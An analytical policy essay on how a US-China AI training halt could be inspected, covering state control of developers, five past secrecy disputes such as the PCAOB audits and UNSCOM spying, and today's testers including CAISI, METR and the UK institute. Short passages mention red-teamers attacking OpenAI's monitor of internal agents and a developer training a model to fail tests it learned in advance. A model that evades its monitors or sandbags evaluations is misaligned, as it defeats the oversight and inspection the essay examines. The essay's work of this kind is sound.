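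Governments can also misjudge which secrets protect their security. Coe and Vaynman report that Soviet leaders came to believe in the 1980s that their military was resisting inspections more to conceal waste and incompetence than to protect Soviet power. An AI developer whose safety testing was poor might likewise be happy for officials to declare its test records too sensitive to show.

Inspectors may also leak secrets deliberately, by reporting to an intelligence service that would look for the most damaging information it could get. Coe and Vaynman cite evidence that the CIA penetrated the inspection teams in Iraq. Repeated visits add to the risk. If each inspection has an independent 5% chance of leaking something important, the chance of at least one leak over ten inspections is about 40%.

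In principle, a neutral body could avoid the problem by telling each side only whether the other was complying. Coe and Vaynman consider this option but point out that both sides must trust the body to report violations and to keep spies out. A body partly staffed by Chinese and American officials would have trouble convincing both sides that it could keep spies out.

One of the two countries may also be ahead. The leading country has more secrets to lose, and the other might welcome a leak it could copy. The leading country may not even want a halt if it expects to win. War on the Rocks notes that some arms control agreements depend partly on both sides accepting parity and mutual vulnerability, and argues that a race which might produce a lasting monopoly may not give them a similar reason for restraint. An agreement looks more plausible if neither country is sure it is ahead, or if both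 fear the model more than they fear each other.

Finally, a and S change as the two governments react to each other. The greatest danger, according to the Cairo Review, is that each will mistake the other's growing control over its developers for militarization. Chinese analysts have taken Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, and its engineers' work inside the National Security Agency, as evidence that Washington will not let a company's values override national security. American analysts often assume that Beijing has already effectively nationalized its developers.

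If Beijing believes that American developers are part of the military, it has more reason to inspect them, but also more reason to fear what American inspectors would do with Chinese secrets. It might respond by restricting its own developers further, which Washington would take as confirmation of its suspicions. Even if the original controls were purely defensive, they could make an inspection harder to negotiate.

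### How state control can make inspection easier

There is also a strong argument that government involvement could make inspection easier, because a private company may have even less reason than a government to let inspectors in.

For the ordinary company in the table, inspection brings the government a loss of 8 and a gain of 50. The company itself has a 20% chance of losing 100, for an expected loss of 20, and gets little direct benefit from catching a foreign competitor's breach. If the company has a veto, it may block an inspection that would leave its country much better off. The American pharmaceutical industry lobbied against biological weapons inspections in the 1990s because it feared losing trade secrets (*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, 2025).

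A government that controls the company can overrule it. It can order managers to open the files, tell employees to answer questions and compensate shareholders for any leak. It can also accept these duties in a treaty, so that a new chief executive can't simply withdraw the company's consent. Baker and colleagues expect governments to constrain private companies in this way under an international agreement. The need for that authority may be growing. Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026) argue in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* that leading AI laboratories can alter global security faster than states and international organisations can design rules.

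Government control could also make inspection more reliable. A government that receives regular reports on every large training run can give inspectors a fuller list than a company that reports only on itself. It would also have more trouble blaming a hidden run on a rogue executive. And it could concentrate the largest runs at a few sites and keep military work elsewhere. Coe and Vaynman's theory supports that arrangement, because a few large sites require less intrusive inspection and inspectors would encounter fewer unrelated secrets.

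The Soviet Union accepted close inspection of a factory it controlled, even though the factory had obvious military secrets. According to *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026), thirty American inspectors lived beside the missile factory in Votkinsk for thirteen years and watched every truck that left.

The example also shows the limits of the argument, since control allowed the Soviet leadership to open the factory but did not make it want to. The government had controlled its missile factories for decades while refusing such inspections. It changed its position after its leaders decided that the security risk was smaller than their military claimed, and after the Americans proposed less intrusive methods.

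Companies aren't always the main obstacle to inspection. The Cairo Review reports that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, suggested an international AI body similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency, potentially with China as a member. The proposal falls far short of offering OpenAI's training code to Chinese inspectors, but it suggests that some developers would at least negotiate. If a company is willing to accept inspection, government control removes a veto the company would not have used and may add the government's own.

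### When control helps and when it hurts

Government control should make inspection easier when the government wants a halt, the company does not, and most of the secrets are commercial. It should make inspection harder when the company is willing but its models or staff are involved in military work. The effect depends on how much power the government has over the company and how much it relies on the company for national security, which don't always go together.

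US agencies use leading models for classified work, which raises S, but US developers are still independent enough to sue the government. A president who wanted a halt might therefore first have to persuade the intelligence agencies to accept the risk and then force a reluctant company to comply.

The Cairo Review concludes that China's government can compel its developers to cooperate more easily than Washington can. If China's leaders wanted a halt, a company's objections would probably not stop them. There is also less public evidence of military work by Chinese developers than by American ones. But Chinese secrecy law protects economic and technological competitiveness, which suggests that the government treats many company secrets as its own. Coe and Vaynman would also expect inspection to be riskier for a closed political system, since foreigners could learn more that the government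 wanted to hide. China may therefore be less willing than the United States to open its developers to inspection, though it could probably do so more easily.

Timing could matter more than either country's political system. Intelligence agencies will want to use a model that reaches the threshold, so S could rise sharply within weeks. The two governments would therefore find it easier to agree on access before anyone has built such a model. Either could still bar inspectors once its own developer succeeded, but the other would notice and could respond before the model had been in use for long.

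## Past disputes in which company secrets were defended as state secrets

Governments have argued over this kind of access for decades. None of the five disputes below involved AI, but in four of them a government or company gave both commercial and national reasons for resisting disclosure. The fifth, in Iraq, shows what can happen when a government uses an inspection to spy.

### US audit inspectors and Chinese companies

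A company that sells shares in the United States must have an outside auditor check its accounts. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created in 2002, checks the auditors. Its inspectors read the auditors' work papers, which record what an auditor examined and why it accepted the company's figures. Congress included foreign auditors because leaving them out would have created a loophole, and the PCAOB now inspects firms in more than 50 jurisdictions.

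For most of that time China kept the inspectors out. In 2009 its securities regulator restricted American access to audit documents on national-security grounds, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Auditing Agreement and Issues for Congress* (2022). The two sides signed a memorandum in 2013 and began trial inspections in 2016, but the trials soon stalled because the PCAOB thought China was showing it too little. In a 2021 report quoted in Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB Issues Report on China, Hong Kong Determinations*, the PCAOB complained that Chinese officials insisted on reviewing the papers before the Americans could read them. By then the PCAOB had reached agreements with more than 20 other foreign authorities, some of which had similar legal requirements.

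China's claim that audit papers could contain state secrets was plausible for some companies. An oil company's auditor may need to look at data on its reserves, and a Beijing court had treated a database of oil wells as a state secret when it imprisoned the geologist Xue Feng. But the restrictions applied to the audit papers of every Chinese company listed in New York, including online retailers.

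The Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act of 2020 barred a company's shares from trading in the United States if a foreign government blocked inspection of its auditor for three years in a row. In December 2021 the PCAOB formally found that China was blocking inspections. The affected auditors had signed reports for 191 companies worth about $1.9 trillion (PCAOB, 2021). China signed an agreement on access in August 2022, well before any company had to stop trading there.

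Neither government published the agreement, reportedly at China's request, and they described it differently. The Americans said that inspectors could choose any audit, read every page and question any of the auditor's staff. China's regulator emphasised that it would take part in the interviews, and it was to pass inspectors the documents they requested, according to Davis Polk's *U.S. and Chinese regulators made progress on PCAOB oversight* (2022). The agreement made some restricted data, such as personal information, "view only". Inspectors could still keep whatever they needed to support their findings, according to Miller Canfield's *U.S. and China Sign Statement of Protocol on China-Based Audit Firms Inspection*.

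The PCAOB tested the agreement by asking for the kinds of files that China had refused before. More than 30 of its staff spent nine weeks in Hong Kong that autumn, inspecting eight audits by KPMG Huazhen and PwC's Hong Kong practice. They picked from categories that Chinese officials had treated as sensitive, such as large state-owned companies. The PCAOB's *FACT SHEET* (2022) reports that the inspectors read thousands of pages and that the Chinese authorities withheld and redacted nothing. On 15 December 2022 the PCAOB withdrew its finding that China was blocking inspections.

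The inspectors saw enough to find faults. By September 2025 they had reported serious problems at every firm they had inspected in China and Hong Kong, according to *Financial Statement Auditors*, a speech by a PCAOB board member. The board also fined three Chinese firms and four people a total of $7.9 million in November 2023.

But the most sensitive information may never have been in the audit papers. Davis Polk expected companies to help decide whether the information they gave their auditors contained state secrets. If a company withheld a secret from its auditor, it wouldn't need to be redacted later. Some companies could also avoid future inspections altogether by leaving American exchanges. Jones Day's *US and Chinese Regulators Sign Agreement on Access to Audit Materials* (2022) points out that five state-owned companies had moved to do so shortly before the agreement.

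The agreement was still in force in autumn 2026, but American officials had begun to doubt it. In February the chair of the US securities regulator told senators that new PCAOB members would look into suspicions that China was gaming the agreement (Roland, *US SEC's Atkins says PCAOB members to review China compliance*, 2026). In October the PCAOB's chairman became the first head of the board to visit mainland China and watched an inspection in Shanghai, according to China Economic Review's *US top auditor visits China for inspections* (2026), so the inspectors no longer work only from Hong Kong. Caixin's *PCAOB在上海进行审计检查 主席现场观摩* (2026) adds that the American side still considered continued full access the key to cooperation.

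The PCAOB case is probably the most encouraging precedent for a conditional halt, because it involves the same two governments and Chinese officials let Americans read files previously guarded on national-security grounds. But an auditor's work papers are a second-hand record of a company, like an outside tester's report on an AI model, and the body in the halt example might need the weights themselves. A company can also avoid PCAOB inspections by giving up its American listing, while a halt would have to cover developers that do no business abroad.

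### Brazil's screened centrifuges

In 2004 Brazil was preparing to open a uranium enrichment plant at Resende, near Rio de Janeiro. The plant uses centrifuges, which spin uranium gas at high speed to enrich it. The same machines can make material for bombs, so the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert civilian uranium to weapons, wanted to see them, but Brazil had hidden them behind panels.

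Brazilian officials reportedly refused IAEA inspectors access twice in early 2004, according to the Arms Control Association's *Brazil as Litmus Test*. In April, inspectors got to the plant but could not see many of the centrifuge parts. Brazil argued that it was protecting trade secrets, and that the technology had taken twenty years of research and cost a billion dollars (MercoPress, *IAEA and Brazil agree on atomic inspection*, 2004). TerraDaily quotes Brazil's claim that no other country had a centrifuge with magnets holding up both ends of the spinning part.

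The Brazilian state owned this trade secret. The navy's technology centre had developed the centrifuges, according to *Brazil develops own uranium enrichment technology* (Planonow, 2006), and a state company ran the plant. The government could therefore have given either a commercial or a military reason for the panels. The commercial reason was more reassuring, because Brazil had run a secret nuclear programme until its president repudiated it in 1990.

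Some outsiders suspected that neither reason was the real one. Rumours persisted that Brazil had secretly acquired the design from either the European company Urenco or Pakistan. If so, the panels were protecting Brazil from embarrassment more than from competition. An inspector could hardly disprove the rumours without looking behind the panels.

In October the two sides agreed on limits for a visit, and three inspectors spent a day at the plant. Odair Gonçalves, the head of Brazil's nuclear commission, said they were checking whether it matched the design information Brazil had sent in advance (Dawn, *UN experts inspect Brazilian N-plant*, 2004). The inspectors reportedly saw the centrifuges' pipes and valves but not the other parts (Arms Control Association, *Brazil, IAEA Reach Inspection Agreement*, 2005). The IAEA accepted an arrangement like this in November, and the first centrifuges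 went into service in May 2006.

Critics thought the IAEA had conceded too much. The Wisconsin Project's *Brazil's Nuclear Puzzle* argued that the screen would make the inspectors' job harder, if not impossible, and that Brazil did not need it, because the IAEA had a long history of protecting commercial secrets. Brazil replied that inspectors could see everything entering and leaving the plant. Gonçalves added that the same panels already stood at Brazil's pilot plant, where inspectors had accepted them.

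Brazil's argument had some merit because inspectors can measure uranium. If they know how much went in, how much came out and how enriched it is, they can learn a great deal without seeing how the centrifuges work. It also made sense to insist on seeing the pipes, since anyone diverting uranium would need a way to get it out of the centrifuges.

A limit on training computation could use a similar compromise. Inspectors could check a company's computing power against the jobs it reports, without seeing its training methods. A capability threshold is harder to verify, because a model's abilities don't have to match any total that inspectors can measure. An inspector who knows exactly how much computation went into a model still can't tell whether it has hidden abilities.

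### Samsung's safety reports

South Koreans who had fallen ill after working in Samsung's chip and display factories, and the families of those who had died, wanted to see the company's files. To win compensation they had to link the illnesses to the work, so they needed to know which chemicals the workers had handled. South Korean employers measure workers' exposure and report it to the labour ministry.

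At first Samsung relied on ordinary commercial secrecy. *South Korea to review toxins data disclosure process* (2016) describes an Associated Press investigation, which found that officials withheld information about toxins at Samsung's request in cases involving at least 10 former workers. In August 2017 the Supreme Court made such secrecy less useful to the company. It ruled for a former worker with multiple sclerosis and held that a court could count an employer's refusal to cooperate in the worker's favour if the refusal made it impossible to identify the hazards.

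In February 2018 a court in Daejeon ordered the release of reports on working conditions at one Samsung plant to the family of a worker who had leukaemia and died in 2014. The labour ministry then decided to release such reports more widely, and Samsung sued to stop it. The company now also argued that the government had designated its production areas as sites of "national core technologies", and that disclosure would be especially harmful while China was promoting its own chip industry, according to *Samsung sues government over disclosure of reports on working conditions*.

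National core technology is a legal category for industrial know-how that the government considers important to the country's security and economy. In CSET's translation, the law lets officials designate technologies in order to make industries more competitive, and a private company's own research can qualify. In this respect the category is closer to China's secrecy rules than to American classification.

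In April 2018 an expert committee at the industry ministry sided with Samsung, finding that a reader could infer core technologies from the process names and the types and quantities of chemicals (Asia Business Daily). An appeals commission then withheld details including the process name, each chemical's purpose, the monthly quantity and the place of work (Asia Business Daily, *Supreme Court Partially Rules in Favor of Banollim's Lawsuit*). The remaining information would have been much less useful to someone trying to show what they had handled, where and how much.

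In 2019 the legislature amended the law so that public bodies could disclose information about national core technology only if doing so would harm neither security nor the economy. The workers' group Banolim went to court over the details that the commission had withheld. In 2021 the Supreme Court ruled partly in its favour, and the workers got some of the information years after they had asked for it.

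The expert committee may have been right about the chemicals, since chipmakers guard their recipes and a competitor could probably learn something from a list of substances and quantities. But other secrecy claims in the dispute look weaker. In an earlier case, a court withheld a safety inspection report because it contained "optimized data" from Samsung's research, although a member of parliament had already read part of the report aloud at a hearing (Park, in *Battle's Not Over for Samsung Leukemia Victims*).

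An AI company's incident reports could cause the same problem. An inspector might want to know only what went wrong, but an explanation of why a model broke into another system could also reveal how the company trains it. As in South Korea, officials might also apply a national label to a report only after someone had asked for it.

An international inspection body should in one way have an easier time than the workers did. The workers wanted documents they could use openly, and Samsung could object that its Chinese competitors would read them too. An inspection body could promise to keep its documents confidential, though that promise would reassure a government less if some of the body's staff worked for that government's main rival.

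### The protocol for biological weapons

From 1995, the members of the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention negotiated a protocol to add the inspection system that the treaty lacks. Under the protocol, countries would have declared certain laboratories and factories, received visits from inspectors and accepted investigations of suspected violations. Many of the sites inspectors might visit belonged to drug companies, and others did secret work on defending soldiers against germs.

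On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the meeting in Geneva that the United States could not support the draft Biological Weapons Protocol. He argued that it would not improve the ability to verify compliance and would put "national security and confidential business information at risk" (Mahley 2001, *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol*). *United States Rejects Protocol* (Rissanen 2001) reported from the talks that he also rejected further efforts to negotiate such an agreement. The negotiations collapsed that summer, and no inspections took place.

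It is hard to tell how much the drug companies' secrets influenced the final decision, because a government with several reasons for refusing does not have to reveal which one matters most. *Proposed Biological Weapons Protocol Unfixable, U.S. Official Says* (Kellerhals, 2001) lists the companies' secrets alongside risks to germ-warfare defences and to international export controls.

Mahley's argument about verification may have mattered more than any of the secrets. He judged that admitting inspectors would achieve almost nothing, so even a small risk of a leak was too much. His judgment is plausible because a small team can grow dangerous germs with ordinary equipment and quickly get rid of the evidence.

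Others thought the administration had the balance wrong. James Leonard, a former US ambassador to the UN disarmament conference, accepted that the protocol was imperfect but told Congress that completing it would improve American security (Mahley (2001), in *The Biological Weapons Convention*, gives both men's views). Pearson, Dando and Sims (2001), in *The US Rejection of the Composite Protocol*, reviewed the American objections one by one and called the decision "a huge mistake". The draft that the United States rejected already gave countries ways to limit what inspectors saw.

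Some of the security secrets soon came out anyway, when American newspapers revealed in September 2001 that government agencies had tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomblet and built a small germ factory from commercially available parts. The projects were meant to improve defences, but a foreign government could easily have suspected otherwise. The Harvard Sussex Program's *The CBW Conventions Bulletin* (2001) argued that routinely declaring the location and general nature of such work would generally reassure other countries, whereas the same facts would cause suspicion if they leaked.

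That is a good argument for AI developers to declare their large training runs and government work early, even if they keep the details secret. A halt should also be easier to inspect than the biological weapons ban, because frontier training needs large data centres, which only a few companies have. But the United States rejected the protocol when it led the world in biotechnology and had a large industry to protect, and it is in much the same position in AI today.

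### The UN inspectors in Iraq

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council required Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons, its long-range missiles and its nuclear programme. A new body, the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM), had to find and destroy the weapons and missiles, and the IAEA handled the nuclear programme. Iraq had lost the war and was under sanctions, so it had little choice but to let the inspectors in. But it hid documents and equipment from them, and claimed that some places were too sensitive to search because they concerned national security or belonged to the president.

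UNSCOM began eavesdropping on the Iraqis responsible for concealment to find out what they were hiding. According to Time, an inspector obtained scanners from Israeli intelligence, and team members carried them around Iraq in backpacks. The operation collected far more material than UNSCOM could handle. UNSCOM had no intelligence service of its own, so it relied on member states to decode the recordings.

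The guards who hid weapons also protected Saddam Hussein, so their radio traffic was useful to anyone who wanted to overthrow him. *U.S. Says It Collected Iraq Intelligence Via UNSCOM* (Lippman and Gellman, 1999) reported that the United States intermittently monitored the guards' coded communications for nearly three years, using equipment that UN inspectors had secretly installed. American officials described the intelligence as a by-product of the search for weapons (Lippman and Goshko, 1999, *'Spying' by UNSCOM Denied*). Kofi Annan, the UN secretary-general, was reportedly convinced, and deeply alarmed, that the inspectors had helped an American effort to undermine the Iraqi government.

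A second operation is harder to defend because it collected information unrelated to banned weapons, without UNSCOM's knowledge. The Arms Control Association's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* (1999) reports that American technicians who installed equipment for UNSCOM hid antennas in it to intercept messages between Iraqi commanders. *U.S. Spied on Iraq Via U.N* (Gellman, 1999) based this account on US government employees and classified documents. The White House acknowledged gathering intelligence but insisted that everything it did was to support UNSCOM (CBS News, *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?*).

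By the time its inspectors left Iraq in December 1998, UNSCOM had inspected extensively and supervised the destruction of large stocks of chemical weapons. The inspectors left shortly before American and British air strikes and never returned. The reports of spying came out over the next three months, and the Arms Control Association judged that they might have "fatally undermined" UNSCOM's credibility. A new body replaced UNSCOM a year after the inspectors left.

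Iraq's dispute with United Nations inspectors shows that governments have a real reason to fear inspectors, even ones who work for the UN. Iraq was hiding things from the inspectors, but it was also right that some of them were helping a government that wanted to remove Iraq's leader. Company secrets played little part in the dispute.

An AI inspection body would have a similar weakness if it depended on member states for expertise. American and Chinese companies and intelligence agencies hold much of the world's knowledge of frontier models, so the body would probably have to borrow staff, testing tools or equipment from them. A promise from the inspectors would not be enough, because UNSCOM itself trusted the equipment that contained the antennas. The inspected country would need to be able to take any borrowed equipment apart and search the software before letting either near a developer's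 computers.

Information can also leak to the side being inspected. UN officials suspected that Iraqis assigned to the United Nations were warning Baghdad where the inspectors would go next, according to a January 1999 press report archived by Global Policy Forum. An AI developer that learned the test questions in advance could train its model to fail them.

### Leverage, narrower requests and trusted procedures

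In each dispute, the side that wanted access could try to make the consequences of refusal worse, ask for less, or offer a procedure that protected the secrets.

| Dispute | Cost of refusing | Narrower request | Protective procedure | What outsiders saw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese audits | High: loss of American listings | No | View-only reading of some data | Complete work papers, by the PCAOB's account |
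| Resende | Moderate: trouble with the IAEA over a new plant | Yes | Panels around the centrifuges | Pipes, valves and the uranium going in and out |
| Samsung | Moderate: court orders | Yes | Removal of process details | Reports with important details missing |
| Biological weapons | Low: criticism from allies | No, though the draft was already limited | Limits on what inspectors could see | Nothing |
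| Iraq | High: sanctions and air strikes | No | Little that Iraq trusted | A great deal, until 1998 |

Leverage has the best record in this table. The clearest evidence is the audit dispute, in which China rejected less demanding arrangements for more than a decade, then accepted a stricter one within two years of the American law. The PCAOB, which had an interest in crediting Congress, attributed the agreement to the law, and the Congressional Research Service also thought the law had probably prompted it. In Iraq, leverage got the inspectors in but did not make the government cooperate once they were inside.

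Narrowing a request helped when the remaining information could still answer the question, as it arguably could at Resende. In South Korea, the commission removed many of the details that sick workers needed most, so the compromise protected Samsung's secrets but undermined the purpose of disclosure. The body in the halt example should therefore decide what evidence would answer its question before it negotiates what to leave out.

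None of the five disputes shows a reluctant government agreeing because of protective procedures alone. The IAEA's record of keeping secrets did not get the panels removed, and the limits in the biological weapons draft did not persuade the United States to accept it. View-only reading may have made it easier for China to accept the audit agreement, but China was still refusing when the PCAOB was already using that procedure in other countries. Procedures probably matter most once a government has some other reason to agree.

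These five cases can't show how often any of the methods works. They were chosen from disputes contentious enough to leave a public record, so they exclude inspections that went smoothly. In several cases more than one thing changed at once, so it is uncertain what caused the outcome.

A halt would also need different leverage. Neither the United States nor China can impose inspections on the other as the victors of the Gulf War did on Iraq. The audit law is a better model, because its penalty depended on the inspectors' own judgement that they could not see enough, and the United States could bear the consequences of imposing it. The obvious equivalent, releasing one country from the halt if the other blocked an inspection, would restart the race that the agreement was meant to stop, and a government that thought it was ahead might welcome that. Threatening to cut off chips or critical minerals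 would be more useful, since each country depends on the other for some of what its AI industry needs.

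## Who may examine US and Chinese developers today

No international body inspects AI developers, but several outside organisations test their models, and a few read their internal files. Testers in Washington and London rely on the developers' cooperation, while the European Union has a legal right to ask for access. Some private evaluators work inside the companies by invitation. Anyone with enough computing power can test Chinese open-weight models without the developer's permission.

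### The US government's testers

The main civilian tester is a small unit of the Commerce Department, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute, and in autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, though most of its reports carry the older name. It cannot require developers to submit a model. Its parent agency, NIST, says in *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* that it makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified tests for risks such as hacking and chemical weapons. The National Security Agency (NSA) helps run the separate classified tests under Executive Order 14409.

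OpenAI and Anthropic already had agreements with CAISI when Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed theirs in May 2026 (Axios, *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026). The Commerce Department soon took down its page about the new agreements, according to the Cairo Review. Outsiders know little about what CAISI may copy or how long it may keep the copies.

CAISI gets more access than an ordinary customer. For a comparison it published in July, CAISI and its British counterpart used American closed models with the filters around them switched off, so that refusals would not hide what the models could do. Switching off the filters does not necessarily remove refusals that the developer trained into the model itself.

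In June, officials told CAISI to pause its public reports while they implemented the executive order, according to a Wall Street Journal story summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. NIST's news page lists draft guidance on testing and assessments of three Chinese models that came out after that instruction, but CAISI seems to have stopped publishing results for American models. It had released such results jointly with Britain in 2024. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, therefore slightly overstates the change when it reports that the unit had stopped publishing its research altogether by November.

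The US government publishes the weaknesses it finds in Chinese models but not those it finds in American ones. One would expect a government to treat its national champions this way, but confidentiality may also explain the difference. American developers hand over their models under agreements that probably include confidentiality terms, while CAISI downloads Chinese models without any such agreement.

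Members of both parties have objected to the silence. Budd (2026), a Republican senator, asked the White House to let CAISI publish as much of its research as possible. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, complained that CAISI had even stopped reporting on censorship in Chinese models, although Trump's AI plan included studying that censorship among CAISI's tasks.

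CAISI would also struggle to support an international inspection. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget. One director lasted four days in April, and the next resigned in July after three months. In October the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director (Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026)). Some critics fear that this will let politicians alter or suppress the unit's findings, while others hope it will bring more money and influence. Either way, Beijing would be unlikely to accept a finding that an American model is safe from people who report to the president's staff.

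The Chinese government has more routine access to its developers, because companies must file their models with regulators for review before offering them to the public. Those reviews largely cover a model's answers to users, so regulators may learn little about whether it can break into a network.

### Models kept inside the company

In the halt example, the American company keeps its finished model in-house, where even the US government might not have seen it. *Under the Radar*, from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, calls this the "undisclosed-models loophole". It estimates that in early 2026 the leading companies' internal models were about two months ahead of anything the public could use. The delay can be longer. OpenAI released its o3 model four months after announcing it in December 2024.

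Government review under Executive Order 14409 covers models that a developer plans to release to outside partners. Officials can also assess whether a model "under development" qualifies, but the institute says it is unclear whether this involves any testing, or at what stage. A company that never releases its models can avoid the process entirely. The institute gives the example of OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever's company, Safe Superintelligence, which the government knows little about because it has never released a model.

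The export-control order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 left a similar gap because it covered only those two models. Anthropic had reportedly finished training a successor to Mythos by late June. If so, its foreign employees could have used that stronger model while the order barred them from Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

The institute wants officials to extend the voluntary reviews to internal models, require companies to hand such models over, or have companies report on them, perhaps monthly. It aims to keep American capabilities away from China and would probably dislike seeing the reports go to an international body. But an inspector would need regular reports on every company's best internal model, including its test scores and the computing power devoted to it, to know which model to ask about. Without them, the US government could mistakenly assure Beijing that no American model had crossed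 the threshold.

### Private evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Some private evaluators can see more than CAISI appears to. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it was giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Six METR employees received company equipment, office space and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

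Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) compares METR's role at the company to that of bank examiners who work inside the banks they supervise. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. The comparison overstates METR's independence, because METR is there by invitation, whereas a bank can't ask its examiners to leave. In September, Anthropic and other companies had signed a voluntary White House accord promising to work with outside auditors or evaluators. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them.

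METR's first long stay at Anthropic lasted eleven weeks, from August to October, and took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff. METR interviewed Anthropic employees about fifteen times and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

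OpenAI followed in November with agreements for four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. During an earlier visit with similar access, one employee of METR and one of Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent three weeks attacking the system that OpenAI uses to watch its internal AI agents. METR reported in October that they had found several new weaknesses.

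An examiner who holds a company's secrets also becomes a target for thieves. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole a key to public models in March and used up a large amount of its credit. In May, attackers probed METR's systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through a connection it had exposed by mistake. METR believes nobody obtained sensitive information in either incident, but it called both near-misses. An international body holding files from every frontier developer would be a much more attractive target, including for the intelligence services of its own members.

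### What Anthropic redacted, and why

METR published its findings on 5 November. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it considered anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast plausible. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. Readers could not check much of this because Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

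According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic said it was withholding confidential details "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk. It could also disclose that Anthropic had redacted evidence and whether METR's findings depended on that evidence, although it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing their contents.

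Anthropic's reason could be commercial, because a competitor that learned how to speed up its own research would catch up. It could be safety, because Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for the whole industry to slow down, and a method that accelerates research works against that no matter who uses it. Or it could be national security, because some of the other developers are Chinese.

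The wording fits the commercial reason best, because it covers all other developers, whether American or Chinese, careful or careless. In October, Anthropic had listed compute and training information as examples of what it withholds for commercial reasons, and METR had been studying information of that kind. Anthropic was also two weeks away from selling shares to the public, when competitors and investors would be reading closely. The safety reason could still be sincere. The same redaction can protect both Anthropic's lead and everyone's time to prepare, and the company doesn't need to say which matters more to it.

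The difference would matter if an international body asked for the same evidence. Anthropic could satisfy a commercial worry by showing the evidence only to people who don't work for a competitor and won't talk to one. A safety worry would also exclude anyone who might pass the method to any developer. If the worry were national security, even a discreet Chinese official would be unacceptable, and the US government would want to decide for itself who saw the evidence. Anthropic did not mention national security, but an official could easily turn its reason into a national security one by replacing "other AI developers" with "Chinese AI developers". The government would then want to guard the secret too, even though nobody had classified it.

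Anthropic let outsiders read evidence that it considered too sensitive to publish, which is somewhat encouraging for a conditional halt. METR also saw a private version of Anthropic's August risk report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. An evaluator can therefore publicly disagree with the company that gave it access, on a question similar to a capability finding.

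But readers have to trust METR about much of the evidence behind its judgement. An American reader who knows METR's record might do so, but a Chinese official would have to trust an American nonprofit's description of evidence that an American company had removed. The hidden evidence can also affect METR's conclusions. In October, after reviewing a different part of the same risk report, METR said that examples missing from the public version had made it think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

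### Britain's access and the June order

The UK AI Security Institute, which has operated since 2023, is the most important foreign government tester of American models. Until 2026, its published tests of individual models covered only American systems, according to Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, by a former State Department official who worked on AI diplomacy. The institute has no legal right to see a model. It depends on agreements with the developers and, as events in June showed, on the US government not interfering.

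RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* quotes the June export-control order as covering "any foreign national". The order made no exception for allied governments. Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 even for trusted partners, so the institute probably lost whatever access it had to these models, unless it got a private exception. There seems to be no public record of one.

The first relaxation of the order covered only American institutions, so it would not have helped the British institute, but any interruption to the institute's access probably lasted less than three weeks. By 23 July the institute and CAISI were publishing joint results that included leading American models with their safeguards off. The episode did no obvious lasting damage to the partnership, but it showed that an ally could lose access overnight through an order aimed at someone else. RUSI adds that European leaders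 met both Trump and Amodei at the G7 summit that month without discussing the order.

British testers are about the easiest foreign inspectors for Washington to accept, because they work for a close intelligence ally, share methods with CAISI, and cannot fine anyone. If an order could cut off even them by accident, an international body with Chinese staff would need written protection from export controls before it started work.

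### The European Union's right to ask

Of foreign public bodies, the EU's AI Office comes closest to having a right to an American developer's data. Article 91 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission, which includes the office, demand documents and other information from companies that sell general-purpose models in Europe. Under Article 92, the office can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. It can request access through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code. The Commission can fine a company that refuses up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Officials must protect any trade secrets they receive.

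The Commission has been able to impose these fines only since August 2026, so there is little record of how it uses this power. RUSI finds developers reluctant to give the office access because it is a regulator. A company may tell a friendly tester about a problem in the hope of getting help, but it will be more guarded with an official who can punish it. An international body whose finding could stop a company's training would meet even more reluctance.

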